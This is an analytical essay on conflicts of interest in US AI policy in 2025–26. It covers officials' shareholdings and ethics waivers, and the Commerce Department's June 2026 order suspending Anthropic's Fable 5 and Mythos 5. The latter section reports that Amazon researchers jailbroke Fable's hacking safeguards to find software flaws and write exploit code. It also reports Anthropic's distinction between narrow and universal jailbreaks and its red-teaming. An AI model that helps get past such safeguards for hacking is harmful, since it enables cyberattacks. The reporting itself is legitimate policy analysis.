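Section 208 exempts the president and the vice-president. Congress wrote this exemption into law in 1989, and the Justice Department had taken the same view of the presidency in 1974. If a president stepped aside, some powers would go unused because the Constitution gives them to nobody else. This argument is a version of the rule of necessity, and it is weaker for the vice-president, who mostly does what the president assigns and could usually hand it to someone else. The exemption did not cover Hegseth or Michael, but it meant that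 section 208 would not have applied to President Trump's order telling every agency to drop Anthropic, even if he had owned shares in a competitor.

### What a certificate of divestiture does

Selling shares to comply with an ethics rule can mean a large tax bill. A certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics lets the official postpone the tax. The official must get the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale.

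Suppose an official paid $1 million for shares now worth $10 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, selling them would normally cost about $2.1 million in tax. With a certificate, the official reinvests the full $10 million and pays nothing yet. The tax office treats the new investment as if it had cost $1 million, so the tax falls due when the official sells it. (If the official dies first, the heirs may never pay it.)

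These certificates are routine. The Office of Government Ethics' public list includes Antony Blinken and Lloyd Austin from the Biden administration and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from the present one. A certificate doesn't waive the conflict, so the official must still stay out of the same matters until the sale goes through. The tax rule also gives officials who could sell at once a reason to wait for the certificate.

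### Emil Michael's xAI shares

Before the Senate confirmed him, Michael signed an ethics agreement, which the Office of Government Ethics (2025) has published. He promised to sell many assets, including shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Tesla, within 90 days of confirmation. He could keep others, including a stake in the AI chip maker Cerebras Systems, if he stayed out of matters that affected them. The Pentagon had decided that recusal from those matters would not substantially limit his ability to do the job.

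The agreement doesn't mention xAI or KQ Partners, the entity through which Emil Michael held his xAI shares, but his general promise to obey section 208 still covered them. The dates of the xAI holding come from IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, which draws on his ethics filings.

| Date | Michael's xAI shares | What the Pentagon was doing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Disclosed at $500,000 to $1 million | Michael was awaiting confirmation, and took office in May |
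| July 2025 | Still held | Chose xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| 18 December 2025 | Certificate of divestiture issued | In talks with Anthropic about its GenAI.mil platform |
| 22 December 2025 | Still held | Announced an agreement to put xAI on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Sold for $5 million to $25 million | Hegseth ordered an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts |
| 27 February to 3 March 2026 | None reported | Excluded Anthropic |

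The sale price was between five and fifty times the value he had disclosed ten months earlier. Officials report their assets in broad bands, so nobody can calculate his gain from these forms. IBTimes UK's headline figure of $24 million is based on the top of the range. No public record shows what he first paid or who bought the shares. If he reinvested the proceeds, the certificate could have let him postpone up to about $6 million in tax.

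The Pentagon's agreements may not have caused the rise in value. Private investors were bidding up AI companies throughout 2025, and by January 2026 they reportedly valued xAI at more than $200 billion. The Pentagon capped each of its July agreements at $200 million, or about a thousandth of that. But section 208 sets no minimum value for private shares, so an official who helps award even a small contract to a company he partly owns may commit a crime.

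The main legal question is therefore whether Michael took part in the xAI agreements. His job was to manage the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. The office that made the July awards came under his authority only in August, so he is more likely to have been involved in the December agreement than in the July one. But if he left matters involving xAI to colleagues, he could lawfully have kept the shares throughout.

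The Pentagon has not publicly explained what arrangement Michael followed. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations". Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told reporters that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI. He thought an official who did so would run a very high risk of breaking criminal law.

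These statements do not directly contradict each other, since Painter described how hard it would be to comply and Parnell claimed that Michael had complied. Recusal works best when an official can separate one company's business from the rest. Such separation is plausible for Cerebras, but much less so for a developer competing with three others for the same military users, because the terms Michael offered one could affect all four.

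The delay before the sale may have an innocent explanation. Shares in a private company have no ready market, and the company may have to approve the buyer. Certificates for assets held through another entity also raise extra questions, which prompted the Office of Government Ethics to send agencies an advisory, *PA-25-06* (2025), in August of that year. Michael could still have stepped aside while he waited, or the Pentagon could have postponed its announcement by three weeks.

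### Did his shares affect Anthropic?

Michael still owned the xAI shares when the Pentagon began discussing GenAI.mil with Anthropic. Whether this was a conflict under section 208 depends on how directly a hard line against Anthropic would have helped xAI. The help would have been direct if the platform had room for only one developer, but it had room for several, so xAI would not automatically have gained whatever Anthropic lost. Still, military staff who could not use Claude would have had to use something else, and Grok was about to be one of the few alternatives.

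He had sold the shares by the time he wrote the memorandum, but he may have formed his view of Anthropic while he still owned them. In Babcock and Loewenstein's road accident experiments, people seemed to become biased while they were absorbing the evidence, and selling shares afterwards cannot undo that kind of bias.

There is also evidence that the shares did not drive Michael's position. Hegseth wanted the same clause from every supplier, and he kept pressing for it after Michael sold his shares. An official with no investments could have taken the same position in the talks.

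Michael's stake in Perplexity, an AI search company, raises the question again for the period of the exclusion. He had disclosed shares worth $2 million to $10 million, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon's Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons*. His ethics agreement allowed him to keep them if he stayed out of matters affecting their value. In March 2026, Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* reported, based on his financial disclosures, that he had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic. As of 2 September, the ethics office's list showed no certificate issued to him in 2026.

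So he probably still held the Perplexity shares when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, but a disclosure form can be months out of date, and an official can sell without a certificate of divestiture and pay the capital gains tax.

It is also unclear whether the exclusion helped Perplexity. The company had no direct contract with the Pentagon, though Gizmodo notes that it had an agreement to offer its search engine to all federal agencies. An order for those agencies to drop Claude might have sent it some users. But Perplexity also sells access to other companies' models, including Claude, so it was also a customer of Anthropic. A prosecutor would find it hard to show a direct and predictable gain.

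Michael had separately promised that for two years he would not work on matters in which an organisation he had recently served was a party. Perplexity was one such organisation, but it was not a party to the dispute with Anthropic. A rule written this way keeps an official from deciding a former company's contract but still lets him decide what happens to that company's competitor.

### David Sacks's waivers

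David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025, relied on waivers. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and stayed with it while he advised the White House. (Michael's list of assets to sell included an interest in a Craft fund.) Sacks could hold both jobs because he was a special government employee, a category for people who work for the government for at most 130 days a year. Section 208 also covers these employees, but they cannot get certificates of divestiture, so Sacks had to pay tax on what he sold.

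The White House issued Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June. According to the first, he and Craft had already sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, at least $85 million of which was his own. In both waivers, the White House reasoned that his remaining holdings were unlikely to affect his work because he had sold or was selling his most significant conflicting assets, and what remained was a small percentage of his total investments.

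The percentage of an official's fortune at stake is a reasonable guide to temptation, because $100,000 matters less to a rich official than to an ordinary civil servant. But readers who do not know the size of the fortune cannot tell how much money the waiver covers. Two per cent of a $500 million fortune is $10 million, and few people would be indifferent to a decision that might double that amount.

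The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in AI-related companies that his policies might help. His filings listed 438 of these companies as software or hardware makers, although they advertised AI products. Sacks rejected the report. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him to sell some types of AI investment and not others, and that government service had cost him money.

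The count of 449 exaggerates the conflict, since almost every software company now claims to use AI and most would gain little from any one White House decision. But the labels in the filings also matter, because the waiver depends on someone having correctly identified which holdings are affected by AI policy. A rule that restricts a large model will affect a company that sells software built on that model, however the company is labeled in the filings.

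If Michael's shares influenced him at all, they would have made him too quick to restrict Anthropic, because someone who owns part of one developer may gain when the government restricts another. Any influence from Sacks's shares would have made him too slow to restrict anyone. He had small stakes in hundreds of companies that use AI, and an investor like that usually loses from a restriction because it makes the companies' products worse or more expensive. Sacks's well-known opposition to AI regulation fits his investments, but it is also common among people who invest in technology, and he may have invested because of that view.

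He left the post in March 2026, saying he had used up his 130 days, and continued as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Section 208 allows a more lenient test for waivers on advisory committees like this one. The appointing official only has to certify that the need for the adviser outweighs the potential conflict, and the interest doesn't have to be small.

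### The government's share of chip sales

The US government itself now has a financial stake in sales of AI chips to China. Companies need its permission to export advanced AI chips there, because the chips could help the Chinese military. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%. To collect this share, the administration imposed a 25% tariff in January 2026 on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way abroad.

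This resembles *Tumey*, where the mayor received his fee only when he convicted. On a $10 billion sale of chips to Chinese companies, the government receives $2.5 billion if it approves the sale and nothing if it refuses. No official keeps the money, but the mayor in *Ward* didn't either, and a president or a commerce secretary might seem to be in his position.

The comparison fails on scale, because the village in *Ward* depended heavily on its court's income, while $2.5 billion is about 0.05% of the roughly $5 trillion the federal government takes in each year. Refusing an export licence would not force any official to close a department. An official who has publicly promised the money may still be reluctant to lose it, because his reputation is at stake.

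The payment also comes from granting permission, whereas the Ohio mayors' income came from punishing defendants. A convicted defendant can appeal on the ground that the judge had an interest in the outcome, but Nvidia has no reason to complain about a licence it wanted. The people who might be harmed if the chips strengthen a hostile army are not parties to the licence and have no due process claim. Courts therefore have little opportunity to apply *Ward* here, even if they thought the temptation was serious.

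An impartial official might count the money as a benefit, because it goes to the public, which also bears the security risk. But Congress set up export licensing to protect national security and foreign policy, not to raise revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Rules like these keep a government from treating a security decision as a source of income. The administration might answer that a tariff on chips entering the country is neither an export tax nor an application fee.

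The administration defended the sales by arguing that the chips were not Nvidia's best and that selling them would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. If that is right, the payment did no harm, but outsiders now find it harder to tell whether officials approved the sales because the risk was low or because of the money.

### The government's shares in Intel

In August 2025 the government also became one of Intel's largest shareholders. It bought about 433 million new shares at $20.47 each, a stake of roughly 10%, mostly with grants that Congress had intended for chip factories. The government agreed not to take a board seat and to vote with the board on most questions, which limits its influence over Intel. But the stake still gives the government a financial reason to favor Intel, since each $10 rise in the share price adds about $4.3 billion to its value.

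The government owns shares in Intel and also decides whether Intel's competitors get the export licences, tariff exemptions and federal contracts they need. Section 208 does not address this conflict, because it covers officials' private interests and no official personally owns the shares. Replacing the officials would not remove the conflict, since it comes from the government's shareholding.

The Intel stake probably has little effect on decisions about individual AI models, since suspending one would hardly change the chipmaker's share price. But if the government owned a tenth of an AI developer, suspending that developer's main model would reduce the value of the government's investment, and suspending a competitor's model might increase it. An individual official with such a stake would have to sell it, step aside from the decision or get a waiver. A government can sell its shares,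 but it cannot step aside from its own powers. Short of selling, it could at most transfer the shares to a separate body that the officials making safety decisions do not control.

### Motives that do not appear on a disclosure form

Section 208 works because investigators can count shares and look up dates. Other motives can be just as strong and leave no such record.

Personal hostility can also create a conflict of interest. Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, reported that Michael publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with a "God complex" during the talks. A few days later, Michael wrote the memorandum assessing whether the company could be trusted. In *Mayberry v. Pennsylvania* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that a judge could not try a defendant for contempt after the defendant had repeatedly insulted him, because few people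 could stay calm enough to be fair. No comparable rule stops a procurement official from judging a supplier he has quarrelled with. One reason is that such a rule would let a company get rid of a tough negotiator by provoking him.

An official who owns no stake in any AI company may still want a friend's company to beat its competitors or an old business opponent to fail. The federal impartiality regulation covers close relatives and recent employers, but in other cases it mostly relies on officials to notice when their neutrality is in doubt. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that many officials will fail to notice.

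Ideology is harder still to regulate. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, and the following February Trump called the company "woke". These were political opinions, and voters elect presidents partly to put people with particular opinions in government. Disqualifying officials for their views on AI regulation would exclude nearly everyone who has thought about it, on either side. The most the law can do is forbid officials to punish a company for its speech, which Anthropic alleged they had done.

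Section 208 covers a future employer only once the official is negotiating or has an arrangement with it. An official who only hopes to join a developer in two years has nothing to declare. Before Michael's confirmation, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked him to promise that for four years after leaving the Pentagon he would not lobby it or take a job with any company he had dealt with there. She also asked him to stay out of matters involving his former employers and clients for four years, as his predecessor, Heidi Shyu, had agreed to do for her former employers. His ethics agreement places a two-year restriction on his work on matters involving organisations he had served, and does not restrict his later jobs.

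A four-year ban would reduce officials' temptation to please a future employer, but it would also be expensive for anyone who expects to return to the technology industry. The Pentagon might then have to choose its AI officials from people who have never worked in the industry and know less about the companies they deal with.

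## The order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new Claude models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. Eighteen days later, the department decided the order had served its purpose. Nearly everyone involved had something at stake, but the clearest conflict was structural, because the same department imposed the restriction, set the terms for ending it and judged whether Anthropic had met them.

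### Three weeks in June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop it from helping with hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defending their own systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so Fable 5's public release depended on its safeguards.

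| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Public |
| By 11 June | Amazon researchers get round Fable's safeguards and tell Anthropic | Anthropic confirms the finding; unnamed sources say Amazon told it promptly |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and the Treasury secretary | Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon |
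| 12 June | Officials tell Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, with a 90-minute deadline | An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic's statement, and a copy of the letter |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | A second letter |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the order | Public statements by both sides |
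| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Public |

This account of Jassy's calls comes from *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). Jassy mentioned his researchers' finding during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos because he feared cyberattacks on banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day and said he was worried about every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

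If this account is right, Jassy reported a problem and did not ask for a ban. But people close to Amazon had a reason to describe the calls that way once the shutdown became controversial.

### How a limit on foreigners became a shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. He instructed Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

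American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreign customers in New York and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rules don't count lawful residents as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have had to check immigration status as well as citizenship. The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

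Business customers made the problem harder because many of them build Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign employees can reach a restricted model through that software without logging in to Anthropic's service. Knowing that a customer was an American company would therefore not have been enough to rule out foreign users.

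The government restricted access for foreigners, and Anthropic decided that it could comply only by cutting off Americans too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests in passing that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. A worldwide outage did put more pressure on the government than a partial one would have. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties and had no time to build a system for checking users. Officials had also demanded a few hours earlier, according to Fortune, that Anthropic withdraw the models if it could not fix them, so they can't have been very surprised when it did.

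### What Amazon had found

The government and Anthropic described the jailbreak very differently. According to Gold's CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said a trusted partner had found a way to give Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic said Amazon's technique had only got Fable to find some software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

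Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. This is the easiest part of Anthropic's case to check, because anyone with access to those models and to Amazon's report could repeat the tests. But Anthropic ran them itself, and its account had become slightly less favourable to the company over time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, mentioned only known, minor flaws. Anthropic disclosed the code on 30 June.

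The earlier example, in which a suspension cost 100 and prevented a harm of 1,000, helps show where the two sides disagree. If attackers could do 90% of the same harm with other models, suspending Fable would prevent only 100 and would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain. This is essentially Anthropic's argument.

The best reply is that the main danger lay in hacking abilities that no other public model offered, not in the flaws Amazon found. Someone had got past the safeguards within two days of release, and the next person might reach those abilities. The full 1,000 counts for that harm.

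Anthropic answered that a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a single behaviour, does not predict a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of behaviours. Before the launch, its own staff, outside firms, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also sets its safeguards to refuse many harmless requests, so that a small breach exposes only harmless work, and it classed Amazon's finding as a breach of this kind. It conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

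Long and varied testing is better evidence about the safeguards as a whole than one successful jailbreak. But officials who had just heard of the jailbreak could not yet know which kind it was, and that is a fair argument for a short pause. The argument would have been stronger if they had given Anthropic their evidence in writing, but the company said on 12 June that it had received only a verbal account.

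### The government's complaint about trust

The fullest version of the government's case starts with who had access to Mythos, rather than with the jailbreak. It comes from two unnamed White House officials in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a reprint of a Washington Post story. They said that several weeks before the order, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive early access to Mythos, which officials approved. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

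A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name and said it had quickly cut that company off. The officials said some of their colleagues were considering export controls by then. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency supported them, while others in the administration thought them too drastic. Amazon's report then seemed to show another in a series of lapses.

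The officials also complained that Anthropic had not treated the matter as an emergency. They had asked it on the Friday morning to send technical experts to Washington, and the experts arrived on Sunday night. Anthropic replied that senior technical staff had met officials by video throughout the weekend. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official similarly blamed the export controls on the company's reaction to the concerns about Fable, more than on the concerns themselves.

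One official accused Anthropic of failing to comply with a voluntary testing scheme. The charge is weak because President Trump had signed the executive order setting up the scheme only on 2 June, and the order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. Anthropic also says the government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The demand of 12 June matters more. If the source familiar with Anthropic is right, officials gave the company a chance to act voluntarily before compelling it, and it neither fixed the jailbreak nor withdrew the models in time. Training the eventual fix took up to two weeks, so in 90 minutes the company could realistically only have agreed to withdraw the models.

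The complaint about Mythos is the most persuasive part of the government's case. It does not depend on how serious the jailbreak was, and if a developer loses track of who has its most dangerous model, or is slow to tell officials, they have a good reason to take control of the access list. But the public has heard the complaint only from anonymous officials, and Lutnick did not mention it in his letter.

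The order also fits neither complaint very well. A licence requirement for Mythos would have dealt with the complaint about its list of users without affecting Fable. The complaint about Fable's safeguards gave little reason to include Mythos, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to chosen organisations. A restriction on foreigners is also an odd response to a jailbreak, since American criminals can use one too. The breadth of the order suggests that officials had stopped trusting Anthropic altogether, that they used the quickest measure available, or both.

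### What each of them stood to gain or lose

- Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and sells Claude through its cloud service, and it also develops models of its own. As an investor and supplier, it stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes it less likely that it exaggerated the jailbreak to hurt Anthropic. As a competitor, it might have gained something.
- The administration was still Anthropic's opponent before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth had refused to reconsider the company's exclusion only nine days before the export order. A fresh finding that Anthropic was careless with dangerous technology would hardly have hurt the government's argument that it was an unreliable supplier.
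- Some officials were angry. "They dug their own grave," one told the Washington Post, and he described Anthropic as the common enemy that had united colleagues who had argued about Mythos for months. Lutnick's stake was different. He had been on the margins of that debate, and the decision to use export controls put his department at the centre of it. An official said that Lutnick was now presenting himself as the friend who would save Anthropic.
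- Anthropic wanted its best product back on sale. It had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It had also designed Fable's safeguards, decided that they were good enough, and then judged that the jailbreak was minor. In the earlier example, a developer that bears only part of the harm restricts its model too late.

None of these stakes proves a motive. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, published by Just Security, reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and observed that the department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. There is some evidence against that explanation. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and that the problem should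 be easy to resolve. The officials themselves said that some of their colleagues had resisted the order. The order also lasted only eighteen days, and an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic would probably have kept it in force for longer.

Anthropic changed who handled its side of the talks, which the Pentagon had not done in the earlier dispute. According to unnamed people cited by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei took a "hands-off role" to reduce friction, and his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead. This was not recusal, since Amodei still ran the company, but it removed a personal quarrel from the talks with little difficulty. The Pentagon could have done the same with Emil Michael.

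### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, security specialists published an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the order. They argued that it took a powerful tool from defenders while their adversaries kept improving, according to Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*. The first signatory, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, told the Washington Post, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." Turner counted more than 50 signatories, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) later counted more than 100.

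The letter's signers were the closest thing to outside experts in the first week. They find and fix software flaws for a living, so they can judge whether a jailbreak that reveals a few simple flaws is alarming. They are also the customers who gain most from Fable and Mythos, so they were probably quick to notice what they would lose under the ban. They could not answer the complaint about who had received Mythos, because outsiders had no way to check the list.

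### Who could review the order

The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets people affected by a federal agency's decision ask a court to set it aside as unreasonable or unlawful. Congress removed most of that protection from export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts the department's work under that Act from the usual rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

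A federal appeals court has read the exemption broadly. *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) concerned computer files for printing guns, which the government had moved from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's. The Ninth Circuit held that Congress had made Commerce's functions under the Act "in effect, judicially unreviewable". People can sue the federal government only where Congress has consented. The usual consent is in the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress had provided that it did not apply to these functions.

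Some routes to a court probably remain. The exemption does not cover civil penalties, which the department can impose only after a formal hearing. Anthropic could therefore have got a hearing by breaking the order and waiting for a fine, but it would also have risked prosecution. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims, so Anthropic might have alleged retaliation for its speech, as it had in the Pentagon case. A challenger can also claim that an official acted wholly outside the law, though the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed.

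Export regulations also let a company ask the department to reconsider. The request goes to the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Jeffrey Kessler held that post, and to grant a request he would have had to overrule his superior, Lutnick.

A customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued instead. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion used Fable to build and run its product and had employees in Canada. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Act. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to stop, although Legion could point out that the department had kept the option of doing the same again.

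The suit raised a serious question about the order's legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. This second power applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner.

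It's also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server in the United States. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. The department might reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, which Anthropic itself has complained about. But the rules don't generally treat the possibility of extracting a technology as a release of it.

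Lawyers disagreed about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. An official whose decision has a doubtful legal basis is normally careful because a judge may review it, but here the official had less reason to expect review.

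The problem is older than this case. Moloney (2025) had already described the bureau's blacklist of foreign companies as slow, opaque and subject to little judicial review.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about the order in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Among their twelve questions were which technical evaluations the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide. They asked for answers by 26 June.

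### How the department ended its own order

In a second letter to Anthropic on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5. The partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department thus allowed the model with fewer safeguards back first, which makes sense if its main concern was knowing who had access.

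It withdrew the whole order on 30 June. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who reported on the letter for Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, adds a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also announced that it would:

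- give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help them
- report significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing
- provide computing power and set up teams for joint security research
- work towards a common, voluntary safety standard for the industry.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter with the government's help. By Anthropic's own measurements, the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

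Lutnick said he lifted the order because of the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that the risks had changed, so he could end the order without discussing whether he should have issued it. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and the department will also judge whether either has happened.

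This case does not look like escalation of commitment, since Lutnick lifted his order in under three weeks. Anthropic's promises may explain why he lifted it. If a company makes concessions, the official can lift an order without losing reputation, because doing so looks like a success rather than an admission of error. Lutnick announced that his office had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5", a description that omits that his own order had taken the model off the market.

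This makes it easier to end a restriction when the company has something to offer, because the official can lift it without admitting an error. But a company whose model was safe all along may have nothing to fix, and can only ask the official to admit the order was a mistake. And if officials can use an order to win promises about future models, they have a reason to issue one that has little to do with the danger of the present model.

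Anthropic's commitments do not show that this happened. They seem sensible, and the company presented many of them as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. It also had its own reasons to want good relations with the government. But the public cannot tell which changes made the models safe enough to release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals, the subject of the original order.

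### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same policy. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had shown officials what the model could do and was limiting the release at their request, as a short-term step before wider access in the following weeks.

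| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Order backed by criminal penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Effect on customers | Lost a product they were using | Waited for a new one |
| Who chose the first users | The department approved a list | OpenAI told the government who they were |
| Published criteria | None | None |

The request to OpenAI is some evidence that the government's concern about hacking was real, because officials restricted OpenAI's model even though the company was not fighting the administration over a supply-chain designation. But the request came two weeks after the order, when any developer could see what might happen if it refused. By then, officials also had a reason to show that they were not singling out Anthropic. The comparison would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had released its model first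 and Amazon had found a similar bypass in it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes both companies' objections to the process. OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Anthropic had called on 12 June for a process in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both would rather sell their models than wait, so their agreement is weaker evidence against the process than it looks. Still, Anthropic was asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of powerful models by a qualified third party.

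### The department explains itself

Kessler gave the fullest official account in July, when he appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Kessler may be right even if Jassy's call came first, since a tip can lead officials to do their own evaluation. But according to published accounts, officials had about a day between the call and the order, and less if they began with Amazon's report on the Friday. They may have relied on earlier work on Mythos.

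He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but he said private letters like this one don't need their formal approval. If the Washington Post's sources are right, officials from several agencies had argued about export controls beforehand. A formal review would have left a record of those arguments.

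His account also made the June order look like a warning to other developers. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme. Deterrence is a legitimate aim of regulation, but here it gives the department another reason to defend the order, because admitting the order was a mistake would weaken the threat.

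Outside critics mostly objected to the procedure rather than the concern about hacking. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that the government had acted in secret and on unpublished criteria, ten days after promising a voluntary framework. War on the Rocks published a proposal to separate the body that evaluates a model from the power to restrict it, so that officials would need a validated finding to keep a restriction in place.

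When pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The only public account of CAISI's conclusions about Fable comes from Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick signed the order. But they may have formed that view only afterwards, and strong safeguards can still have a flaw worth fixing. CAISI could settle the point by publishing its findings, but it is part of the department that those findings might embarrass.

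## The US testing centre and its dependence on the White House

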